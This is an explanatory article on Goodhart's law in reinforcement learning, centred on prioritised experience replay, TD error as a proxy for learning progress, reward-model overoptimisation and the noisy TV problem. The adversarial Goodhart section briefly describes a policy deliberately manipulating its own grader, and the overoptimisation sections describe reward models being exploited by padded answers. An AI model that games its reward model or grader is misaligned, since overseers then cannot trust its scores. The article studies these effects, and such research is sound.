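# Goodhart's Law and Training Data in Reinforcement Learning: When TD Error and Other Proxies Stop Tracking Quality

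## Reinforcement learning from stored experience, and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many agents store a record of past experience and train on it repeatedly. Their designers often rank or filter this record by a number that is easy to compute, such as the size of the agent's prediction errors. That number is a proxy for a target property that nobody can observe directly during training, such as how much the agent would improve by training on a given piece of experience. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, optimising a proxy tends to weaken its link to the target property and sometimes reverses it.

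### States, values and the TD error

At each time step an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a next state. These four items make up a transition, the smallest unit of recorded experience, and a sequence of transitions is a trajectory. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses: for every state it gives a probability to each available action. Following a policy yields a run of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum,

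G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions of the value function and the Q-function. The value function V(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy usually does in that state. If V(s) is 2 and turning left has a Q-value of 2.5, turning left has an advantage of 0.5, and the policy would do better by turning left there more often.

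An agent does not know these values. It holds estimates of them, nowadays usually in a neural network, and corrects each estimate by comparing it with what follows. The gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s the state the agent left and s′ the state it reached. Suppose the agent values s at 2 and s′ at 3, receives a reward of 1, and uses a discount of 0.9. The update moves the old estimate towards the learning target, which is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The TD error is 3.7 − 2 = 1.7. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the estimate for s from 2 to 2.17.

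Of that 3.7, only the reward of 1 came from the environment. The remaining 2.7 is another of the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. The TD error also depends on chance. If the same action had happened to bring a reward of −1, the TD error would have been −0.3. Even if the value estimates were exact, so that the TD errors after a given action averaged to that action's advantage, single errors would still vary around that average wherever rewards or next states are random.

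### Why agents keep old experience

A replay buffer stores past transitions. At each training step, the algorithm draws a small batch and updates the network on it, so each transition can be used in many updates. *Advances in Experience Replay* (Tammineedi, Wan and Xu, 2018), a project report from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the buffer as one of the parts that made it possible to use large neural networks for Q-learning, which estimates the Q-function of the best available policy.

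Q-learning can use old data because its learning target doesn't depend on why the agent took the recorded action. It takes the reward and the next state from the record, then selects the best next action according to its current estimates. Transitions from an earlier, less skilled version of the agent, or from a different agent, therefore remain usable. Researchers call this off-policy learning. A method that averages the complete returns of the current policy can't reuse old data in this way, because those returns reflect how the agent behaved under earlier policies.

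Reusing stored experience reduces the need to collect new experience, which can be expensive, especially with a physical robot. Successive transitions also resemble one another, and a network that trains on them in order tends to fit the most recent ones and lose what it learned earlier. Sampling from a large buffer mixes them. A buffer also preserves rare events, such as the one time the agent reached the goal by chance. Hindsight experience replay, one of the techniques that Tammineedi and colleagues tested, replaces the goal the agent was aiming for with the one it reached and recomputes the reward, which turns a failed attempt at one task into a successful example of another.

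Uniform replay draws every stored transition with equal probability, so many updates go to transitions from which the agent has nothing left to learn. Prioritised replay draws transitions with a large absolute TD error more often, on the reasoning that a large error means the agent still has something to learn. Tammineedi and colleagues acknowledge that this score is a proxy, since nobody can know in advance how much a transition will help the network.

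### What "quality" means for training data

The "quality" of training data can mean either learning progress, which is how much an update on the experience improves the learner, or whether the recorded behaviour is worth copying. The same recording can score high on one and low on the other.

When a robot arm drops a cup, a Q-learning agent that had expected success receives a large correction and may learn a lot from the transition. An imitation learner, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions, would learn from the same recording to drop cups. A flawless expert run is excellent material for imitation, but an agent that already predicts every step of it correctly will barely change its value estimates.

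Learning progress also depends on the learner and the stage of training, because the same transition can be instructive early on and useless a thousand updates later. The merit of a piece of behaviour depends mainly on the task. The two properties therefore have different proxies. The usual proxy for learning progress is the absolute TD error. For behaviour, designers use the return of a trajectory, the estimated advantage of an action, or the score of a reward model, which is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. Using a proxy for one property to measure the other causes problems. In the worked example above, a reward of −3 instead of 1 would give a TD error of −2.3. That is larger in absolute size than 1.7, so prioritised replay would draw the bad outcome more often than the good one. This may be right for a learner correcting its estimates,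 but it would be a mistake for a learner copying behaviour.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when an authority puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The paper is reprinted in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording. The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Strathern used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities.

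The difference between the two wordings matters for training data. Goodhart wrote about pressure on a relation between quantities. The popular version leaves out both the relation and the amount of pressure, so a measure seems to fail as soon as anyone targets it. Karwowski and colleagues interpret the law as a more gradual effect in reinforcement learning. In their account, optimising a proxy reward improves the true objective at first, but once the correlation between the two breaks down, further optimisation makes the true objective worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it does harm.

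### Regressional Goodhart and the Gaussian formula

Scott Garrabrant proposed in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each a simple model. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and the hardest to avoid. It arises whenever the proxy equals the target property plus some noise, because selecting for a high score also selects partly for high noise. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably play worse than the best six-foot-three professional.

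In replay, let X be the learning progress that a transition would bring and let its score be P = X + Z, where Z is noise independent of X. A sampler picks a transition with score p. If X and Z both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the expected learning progress is

E[X | P = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this formula for reward models, with the true reward as X. When both means are zero and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half and the expected target value is p/2, so a transition with a score of 4 has an expected target value of 2. Symmetry gives the same answer, because X and Z have identical distributions and each must therefore account for half of their sum on average. If the noise has three times the variance of the target, the fraction drops to a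 quarter and a score of 4 gives an expected target value of 1.

The score therefore overstates the target, but a higher score still means a higher expected target. *Goodhart Taxonomy* concludes that, under regressional Goodhart alone, the option with the largest proxy value remains the best choice. To estimate that option's true value without the inflation from selection, one can score it again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this kind of shortfall is irreducible error and not what the law is about, since the law suggests something unexpected going wrong. This objection has some merit. Gao and colleagues reason similarly. This model predicts that the true reward always rises with the proxy, but in their experiments it rose and then fell, so they conclude that some other mechanism or kind of noise must have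 been at work.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the Gaussian case benign. When a selector keeps only items that score above a threshold m, the expected target value of those items grows in proportion to m, while the correlation between their scores and target values shrinks roughly as 1/m. For a replay buffer, this would mean that a batch of top-scoring transitions is still better than a random batch, although the scores would be little help in identifying the best of those transitions.

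Selection works less well when the target is thin-tailed and the noise is heavy-tailed. An extreme score is then nearly always an extreme error, and if the noise is independent of the target, selecting harder eventually stops helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which selecting harder lowers the expected target. The target has an average of 1, and the noise tends to be large when the target is small. Above a high threshold m, the expected target is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest value the noise can take and a larger b means a thinner tail. For η = 1, b = 3 and m = 10, this is 0.01, a hundredth of what picking at random would give. Oddly, a thinner tail makes the fall steeper, and b = 4 gives 0.001. The harm in this example comes from the dependence between noise and target, together with the heavy tail.

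None of these models describes a real buffer exactly. Absolute TD errors cannot be negative, and their noise may depend on what the agent has left to learn. The "half" is best taken to show only the direction of the effect.

### Extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads outside the range in which the proxy and the target were observed to move together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It adds that the extremal case is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

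Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a proxy can fail at extreme values. The proxy may be a simplification that fits well only in the familiar region, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. Or a different process may take over at the extremes, as when an anemometer reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A reward model can fail in the first way. Gao and colleagues imagine one trained on answers among which the longer were always better. It learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation against it produces answers far longer than any in its training data. They had observed overlong answers of this kind in other experiments. The second kind of failure could occur in a replay buffer if moderate TD errors mostly reflected gaps in the agent's knowledge while the largest came from a faulty sensor. A sampler that favours the largest errors would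 then fill its batches with faulty readings.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example. A proxy and a target follow a correlated normal distribution, except that only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. Picking the highest proxy value from a few samples also yields a good target value, because the two are correlated. With enough samples, though, the boundary determines the pick, which approaches the point on the circle where the proxy is at its maximum and the target is zero.

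Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that is correlated with the target but doesn't cause it. The two may be correlated because they share a cause or because the target affects the proxy, so forcing the proxy up doesn't change the target. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which adds nothing to what the students know. In reinforcement learning, an engineer might notice that TD errors shrink in runs where the agent improves, and then try to shrink them. Dividing every reward by ten would shrink the values by the same factor and reduce the error in the worked example from 1.7 to 0.17, but the agent would be no better at its task.

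Gao and colleagues suggest that informativeness might make answers both longer and better, so a reward model that learned to favour length would reward padding. They expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the label would depend on what the optimiser does. Choosing long answers from an existing set is selection, where a mistaken causal model only worsens the regressional or extremal effect. Writing padded answers is intervention, so that case would count as causal Goodhart.

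Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent that has its own goals, knows or guesses the measure, and acts on that knowledge. The usual example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A company that buys recorded robot demonstrations and pays only for those above a certain score would give its suppliers a similar incentive. The policy itself could also be the adversary, if it deliberately manipulated its own grader. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in 2022 because they judged the GPT-3-series models in their experiments too weak for such strategies, but they warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models became capable of them. If training pushes a policy toward outputs that the reward model misjudges, without any such intent on the policy's part, extremal Goodhart is an adequate description.

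### Selecting data and training a policy

"Optimising a proxy" can refer to two quite different procedures. A sampler draws the items that already score high from a fixed collection of experience, much as an employer might choose from a pile of applications by exam result. Policy training changes the agent's behaviour so that new experience scores higher, much as a teacher might coach pupils for the exam.

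A sampler is always subject to regressional Goodhart, because its top picks always include some that scored high by luck. It is subject to extremal Goodhart to the extent that the collection contains extremes, and it finds more of them the more strongly it favours high scores. Causal Goodhart does not arise from sampling alone. *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes it from the other three types by testing whether the effect disappears when one only selects cases with a high proxy value and does nothing to produce them. Adversarial Goodhart affects a sampler only if whoever supplies the data has an interest in what gets selected.

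Policy training is open to all four. It can act on the causes of the score, so it can raise the score in ways that bypass the target. If an agent is rewarded for encountering large TD errors, it can learn to seek out places where outcomes are random, whereas a sampler could at worst replay random outcomes that the agent had already met. Policy training can also shift the distribution of outputs further than selection can. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, a form of selection that draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Both methods used the same reward model. They measured how far each method moved the distribution of answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n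 − 1)/n, which is about 6 at n = 1,000 and only about 10 at n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

However, Gao and colleagues point out that distance is a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place, because a policy can change in ways that do not affect the reward. When they plotted the true reward against the proxy score instead, selection and training looked much more alike. The choice between them therefore does not by itself determine how much harm a given gain in the proxy will do.

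Within a single batch, prioritised replay only selects from stored transitions, but over a whole training run it also influences which transitions enter the buffer and how they are scored. The network trained on the selected transitions chooses the agent's next actions, which produce new transitions, and it computes the TD errors that the sampler uses to rank them. The protection that pure sampling offers against causal Goodhart is therefore only partial.

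## Why prioritised replay uses the TD error, and what it gained

The standard form of prioritised replay comes from *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), a Google DeepMind paper. Ideally, the method would rank transitions by expected learning progress. Measuring that would require performing each update and comparing the new value estimates with the true values, which the agent doesn't have. Schaul and colleagues therefore used the absolute TD error, which indicates how surprising a transition is to the agent, and called it a "reasonable proxy".

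The TD error was also convenient because Q-learning already computes it and changes its estimate in proportion to it. Prioritised sweeping, a planning method from 1993, had set a precedent by first updating the states whose values would change the most. For an agent that keeps its values in a table, the TD error measures exactly how far an update will move an estimate. Learning progress also requires the estimate to move closer to the true value, which the TD error alone can't establish.

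### The Blind Cliffwalk and the hindsight oracle

Schaul and colleagues built a toy problem, the Blind Cliffwalk, to find out how much the order of replay could matter. The agent must pass through a row of n states. In each state, one action is right and the other ends the attempt. The only reward is 1, for the right action in the final state. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The researchers filled the replay buffer by running every possible sequence of actions once. With 16 states, this produced 131,070 transitions, only one of which contained a reward.

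One agent replayed these transitions uniformly. A second used a hindsight oracle to pick the transition that would most reduce the error of the whole value function. The oracle selects directly for learning progress, which is possible only in a problem small enough for the researchers to know the correct value function. This agent needed exponentially fewer updates than the uniform one. A third agent always replayed the transition with the largest recorded absolute TD error, and it also learned far faster than the uniform one.

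The TD error works well in the Blind Cliffwalk because replaying the transitions with the largest errors spreads value backwards along the successful path. The rewarded transition has a large error at first. Replaying it raises the estimate for the last state, which raises the learning target for the transition leading into that state, so the next large error appears one step further back. The setting is also especially favourable to the proxy because rewards and next states are fully predictable, so the agent can remove every error.

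Even so, the greedy agent needed random or optimistic starting values. If all estimates start at zero, an unrewarded transition's estimate and learning target are both zero. Its TD error is then zero even if its estimate is badly wrong, and a greedy sampler does not replay it until the errors on other transitions are nearly zero.

### The algorithm

Greedy selection has other weaknesses. The agent recomputes the TD error only for transitions it replays, so a transition with a low error on first visit may never be replayed. A single noisy reward can push a transition to the front of the queue. Because a neural network reduces its errors slowly, a greedy sampler keeps replaying the same few transitions, and the network may overfit to them.

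Schaul and colleagues therefore made the selection random, with better odds for larger errors. Each transition i has a priority

pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

where the small constant ε gives even a transition with no error some chance of selection. The probability of drawing it is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where the exponent α sets the selection pressure. At α = 0 all transitions are equally likely, which is uniform replay. At α = 1 the probability is proportional to the priority. The table gives the probabilities for a buffer of four transitions, with ε = 0.01.

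| Absolute TD error | α = 0 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 46.7% | 56.8% |
| 1 | 25% | 30.9% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| 0 | 25% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

A second variant sets the priority to 1 divided by the transition's rank when the buffer is sorted by absolute TD error. At α = 1, the same four transitions would have probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Ranks don't depend on error size, which protects against outliers. If a faulty sensor turned the error of 2 into 200, the proportional variant at α = 1 would draw that transition more than 99% of the time, while the rank-based variant would still draw it 48% of the time. But ranks also discard real differences in scale, such as those between a rare reward and thousands of small errors.

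Unequal sampling biases the updates, so the algorithm multiplies each one by an importance weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

N is the number of transitions in the buffer, and β sets the strength of the correction, from none at 0 to full at 1. The algorithm then divides all weights by the largest, so they can only shrink an update. In the example with α = 0.6, the transition with an error of 2 gets a weight of about 0.28 at β = 0.4 and about 0.04 at β = 1, while the transition with no error keeps a weight of 1. Schaul and colleagues raised β gradually to 1 over training. They reasoned that a small bias matters little early in training, when the policy and the learning targets are changing anyway.

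"Prioritized Experience Replay" argues that prioritisation still helps a neural network under full correction, even though the agent learns less from each visit to the high-error transitions it sees more often. A gradient is reliable only for small steps, so many small updates on a difficult transition are safer than one large one. In a comparison on a few games, uncorrected prioritisation learned faster at first, but full correction was less likely to settle early on a poor solution.

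A new transition enters the buffer with the highest priority so far, because the agent hasn't yet computed its TD error. This makes the agent more likely to train on recent experience. Schaul and colleagues considered this useful because they had noticed that, under uniform replay, some transitions leave the buffer before the agent ever trains on them. The rule worked less well at larger scale. In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) ran hundreds of copies of an agent that fed one shared buffer. With so much new data at maximum priority, the learner would have trained almost entirely on the newest transitions, so they had each copy compute TD errors before sending its transitions.

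### Results on Atari games

The main experiments used Atari games and two existing agents, both with uniform replay. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to play from the screen image, and Double DQN is a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values. Both kept the last million transitions and drew 32 of them after every four new ones, so they replayed each transition eight times on average. Scores are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert.

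With rank-based prioritisation, DQN's median score over 49 games rose from 48% to 106%, and its score improved on 41 of them. Double DQN's median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128% with proportional sampling, which beat the baseline on 42 games, and to 113% with rank-based sampling, which beat it on 38. Measured by the median game, the proportional variant matched Double DQN's best performance after 38% of the training time and the rank-based variant after 47%. Mean scores also rose, from 418% to 551% with proportional sampling, but a single game, Video Pinball, dominates the mean.

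The larger of these gains is less reliable. The prioritised DQN was an early version without importance weights, which instead lowered α from 0.5 to 0 during training. It also took 1% of its actions at random in the final evaluation, against 5% for the DQN baseline, and this alone could have raised its scores in games where a single mistake greatly lowers the score. The Double DQN agents all used the same rate. All the prioritised agents trained with a quarter of the baseline's step size, because their updates were typically larger. The reported scores come from one training run per game, but a repeat of the Double DQN comparison on a selection of games, with eight random initialisations, showed clear differences between the methods despite substantial variation between runs. The evidence for faster learning is good, but a gap of two points, such as that between 111% and 113%, is weak evidence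 of a real difference.

Schaul and colleagues expected the rank-based variant to be more robust and were surprised that the two variants performed about equally well. They suspected clipping was the reason. The agents clipped all rewards and TD errors to the range from −1 to 1, which ruled out the extreme values that ranks guard against. The Atari results therefore provide little evidence about extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy at unusually high values.

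"Prioritized Experience Replay" also tests the idea on image classification. The experiment removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard set of handwritten digits, then sampled the remaining images according to their most recent errors. The network did better on an untouched test set than one trained with uniform sampling, and nearly as well as one trained with a hundred times more weight on the rare digits. In this setting, a high error usually meant that the network could still learn from the image.

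### Caveats in the original paper

Schaul and colleagues wrote that the TD error can be a poor estimate of learning progress when rewards are noisy. In an appendix, they described it as problematic whenever some transitions are unlearnable. A transition may be unlearnable because its outcome is random, because the agent doesn't observe enough of its surroundings to predict it, or because the network is too small to represent the answer. In each case, the error stays high however often the agent replays the transition.

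"Prioritized Experience Replay" also proposes ranking transitions by how much their TD error has changed since the last replay. If a transition's error falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the agent has been learning something. If it stays near 1.0 over many replays, the agent probably has nothing to gain from that transition, but the plain TD error would keep ranking it first. The change in error is a noisy measure, because updates on other transitions also affect it. In preliminary experiments it did no better than the absolute TD error, though the paper notes that this might reveal more about the nearly deterministic test environments than about the measure. Atari games contain few of the transitions that the measure would have filtered out, so its failure there is weak evidence against it.

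"Prioritized Experience Replay" also describes other possible scores. One was the size of the change an update makes to the network's parameters, which could leave the optimiser to damp noisy gradients. Another gave more priority to outcomes that were better than expected than to those that were worse by the same amount, on the theory that pleasant surprises are rarer and more informative. Preliminary tests of such asymmetric scores were inconclusive. A third would raise the priority of the step leading into a state whose value had just changed a lot, because that step's learning target had changed too.

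### The value of an experience

The 2015 paper offered intuition and experiments, but no proof that the TD error has anything to do with learning progress. Li, Lu and Miao (2021), in *Revisiting Prioritized Experience Replay*, supplied a partial one. They defined the value of an experience as the increase it brings in expected future reward. For Q-learning this becomes the change in the estimate for the best action in that state:

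value = maxₐ Q_new(s, a) − maxₐ Q_old(s, a)

An update changes one action's estimate by the step size times the TD error. Changing one number in a list by some amount cannot change the list's maximum by more than that amount, so the absolute value of an experience never exceeds the step size times the absolute TD error.

Suppose an agent estimates 2 for turning left and 1 for turning right, and the step size is 0.5. A TD error of 0.8 on turning left raises the best estimate from 2 to 2.4, so the experience has a value of 0.4, the most the bound allows. The same error on turning right raises that estimate from 1 to 1.4, which leaves the best estimate at 2, so the experience has no value. An experience with a small TD error therefore always has a small value, but one with a large TD error can also have little or no value. Li and colleagues recorded an agent's transitions in a small maze and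 found that many had a high TD error and a value of zero.

They also worked out how many updates the agent needs on average to learn the best policy in a corridor of N cells, with four possible moves and a reward at one end. Uniform replay needs 4N², replay by largest TD error needs 4N, and replay by true value needs N. With ten cells, that is 400, 40 and 10 updates. Replay by TD error needs more updates than replay by true value because it also selects moves into the side walls. Once the agent has learned that a cell next to the goal is valuable, bumping into a wall there and staying put produces a large TD error, even though the agent should never do it.

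The proof measures value by the agent's own estimates, a limitation that matters for Goodhart's law. If the learning target is too high, an update towards it counts as a gain, and correcting an overestimate counts as a loss. For neural networks, Li and colleagues also replaced the updated estimate in the definition with the learning target, because the effect of a gradient step would otherwise break the inequality. The bound therefore applies to the intended change in the estimate, which may differ from the actual change.

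Prioritising by TD error still helped in practice, and the theory suggested an improvement. On nine Atari games, with a form of DQN that also rewards varied behaviour, it beat uniform replay by 11.8% on average. Multiplying the TD error by the probability of the recorded action under the agent's policy increased the advantage to 18.0%. The multiplication lowers the priority of errors on actions the agent would hardly ever take, the kind that wasted updates in the corridor.

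### Adoption

Other researchers quickly built prioritised replay into their agents. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six extensions of DQN and then removed them one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning, which uses several successive rewards in each learning target, caused the largest drops in median score. Rainbow predicts a distribution of returns, and it used the training loss on that distribution as its priority instead of the absolute TD error. Hessel and colleagues thought this loss might cope better with randomness because it can keep falling even when returns are unpredictable. Their result therefore supports sampling by error in general more than using the TD error specifically.

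Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, list twelve leading Atari agents published between 2017 and 2024. Eleven have a replay buffer, and ten of those use prioritised replay, including MuZero, Agent57 and EfficientZero. The exception is Dreamer-v3, whose developers found that prioritised replay improved their agent but chose uniform replay because it was easier to implement. Pleiss and colleagues add that no rival scheme is used nearly as widely, and suggest that missing code, narrow tests and extra computation limited the adoption of several alternatives.

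This record shows that prioritised replay is useful on Atari, where it was mostly developed. It is weaker evidence that the TD error closely tracks learning progress, because even a loose proxy can beat random sampling. The gains are also not universal. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) reports that prioritisation made no significant difference for agents with larger buffers.

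Prioritised replay remains in use. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the 2015 formulas to train language models and vision-language models, which process both images and text. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), TD-error priority raised the success rate after a million steps from 0.20 to 0.76 on DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door, and from 0.44 to 0.62 on a second task, Scene-5. Priorities from a vision-language model alone reached 1.00 and 0.88. Multiplying the two scores left the success rate at 1.00 on DoorKey but raised it to 0.94 on Scene-5, so on that task the TD error added information that the vision-language model's score lacked.

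## High error from noise that cannot be learned

Schaul and colleagues warned in 2015 that random outcomes can keep the TD error high. Since then, researchers have separated the part of the error that comes from noise and tried several scores that exclude it.

### Reducible and irreducible error

Let Q be the agent's estimate for an action, and let Y be the learning target. If the same action can bring different rewards or lead to different states, Y varies around some mean m. The TD error is then

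δ = Y − Q = (Y − m) + (m − Q)

Squaring this and taking the average removes the cross term, because Y − m averages to zero. What remains is

E[δ²] = (m − Q)² + Var(Y)

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to explain where prioritised replay goes wrong. The first term is the epistemic uncertainty, the error in the agent's estimate, which training can remove. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the outcome, which would remain even if the estimate were exact. Prioritising samples by learning progress requires the first term, but the TD error contains both.

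Suppose an agent has fully learned the value of an action whose reward has zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. The epistemic term is zero, the squared TD error averages 4, and the absolute TD error averages 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6. Another transition has no noise, but the agent's estimate for it is wrong by 0.5. At α = 1, prioritised replay draws a noisy transition about three times as often as the noiseless one, although only the noiseless one can still improve the agent's estimates. Reducing α to 0.6 lowers the ratio to about 1.9.

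The imbalance grows as the agent improves. Ten updates with a step size of 0.1 shrink the error of 0.5 to about 0.17, while the average error on the noisy action stays at 1.6. The sampler now weights the noisy transitions nine times as heavily. Storing transitions makes individual cases worse because a stored reward never changes. If that reward was 5 above the mean, the transition has an error of about 5 whenever the estimate is correct. Replaying the transition raises the estimate, and other transitions with the same action bring the estimate back down.

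The Gaussian model of regressional Goodhart gave every transition the same amount of noise, so a higher score always meant a higher expected target. When noise is unequal, a higher score can mean a lower expected target. For example, half the transitions in a buffer might be noiseless, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the other half are fully learned and have noise of standard deviation 2. As the observed error rises from 0 to 1, the expected reducible error rises to about 0.74. Above 1 it drops to zero, because only noise produces errors that large. At α = 1, about three quarters of all draws would go to the fully learned transitions, which have no reducible error.

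### The noisy TV problem

Researchers who study exploration met the same difficulty in the early 1990s. They gave an agent a model that predicts its next observation and a "curiosity" reward equal to the model's prediction error, to draw it towards places it didn't yet understand. The noisy TV problem is named after a thought experiment in which such an agent comes across a television that changes channels at random. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded and stays in front of the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and the first proposed solution to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. The solution was to reward only prediction errors that fall over time.

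Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put the thought experiment into practice in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. In its general form, their curiosity reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened next. Even with a perfect model, the agent therefore receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. A fair coin gives a reward of log 2, about 0.69, on every flip. A television with 100 equally likely channels gives log 100, about 4.6, on every change of channel, so an agent that maximises this reward prefers the television. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model, or an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, can cause the same problem even when the environment is not truly random.

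They found no such effect in ordinary games. Agents with curiosity as their only reward scored better than random play in about 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the agent encoded the screen. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers had to build a 3D maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Agents with the goal reward alone never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

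One of the agents in the maze used a filter that keeps only the features of an observation that help infer which action the agent took. This filter should ignore a television that changes by itself, but it fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's action.

More recent exploration methods still have this problem to varying degrees. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares two agents in a small grid with a noisy-TV room. One uses random network distillation, which gives a novelty bonus for states where a trained network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random one. The other, SGCRL, learns to reach a given goal. The first agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as SGCRL, but its success rate fell only slightly more, by about 11% compared with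 8%.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the 1991 idea of rewarding improvement, with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. The paper tests this method on images of handwritten digits, with one predictable transition and one that leads from a 1 to a random image of another digit. The method gave both transitions similar rewards from the start, and these fell to zero after about 150 steps. AMA, an earlier method designed to withstand noise, took about 400 steps to reach zero and temporarily gave the random transition a higher reward.

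Prioritised replay has a milder version of the problem, because the sampler can waste updates only on noise the agent has already recorded. Methods that choose whole training tasks by a similar score can also select a task because its outcomes are random, not because the agent can learn from it.

### Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues keep the sampling formula of prioritised replay but change the score. Their method, UPER, estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, using an ensemble of predictors that start from different random values and learn from different parts of the data. Each predictor outputs a set of quantiles, which describe the whole distribution of possible returns rather than only its average.

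If the predictors disagree about a quantile, they haven't seen enough data to settle it. The average disagreement, E, is therefore an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If they agree that the quantiles lie far apart, the return itself is random, so the variance of the averaged quantiles, A, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. UPER also adds a distance-to-target term, D, which is the squared gap between the learning target and the ensemble's average prediction. Disagreement alone would miss the case in which all the predictors make the same mistake. If they started with identical values, for example, E would be zero before they had learned anything. The priority is

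p = ½ log(1 + (D + E) / A)

The formula comes from a problem in Bayesian statistics. Someone whose belief about a mean has variance σ² observes one sample with noise variance τ². The information gained is the reduction in the entropy of their belief, ½ log(1 + σ²/τ²). If σ² is 1, a sample with noise variance 0.25 yields a gain of 0.80, while one with noise variance 4 yields 0.11. The initial uncertainty about the mean is the same in both cases, but the less noisy sample removes more of it, so UPER divides by the noise instead of just leaving it out of the score.

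The first test was a bandit problem, in which an agent estimates the average payout of several slot-machine arms. All five arms paid 2 on average, but the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.1 on the steadiest arm to 2.1 on the noisiest. The buffer held one reward per arm, which the agent replaced with a new one after each replay. Sampling by TD error favoured the noisy arms at the expense of the steadiest. Over ten runs, UPER estimated the averages more accurately than TD-error sampling did, and almost as well as an oracle that ranked arms by their true distance from the correct mean. Ranking arms by how rarely the agent had sampled them was more accurate than TD-error sampling but less accurate than UPER, because visit counts don't reflect how slowly the agent learns from noisy arms.

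The second test was a gridworld with noisy rewards near the start and a larger, certain reward at the end. Replay by TD error concentrated on the noisy states but still learned faster than uniform replay, and UPER learned fastest. In this test UPER measured epistemic uncertainty with visit counts, so the result is stronger evidence for the general approach than for the ensemble estimates.

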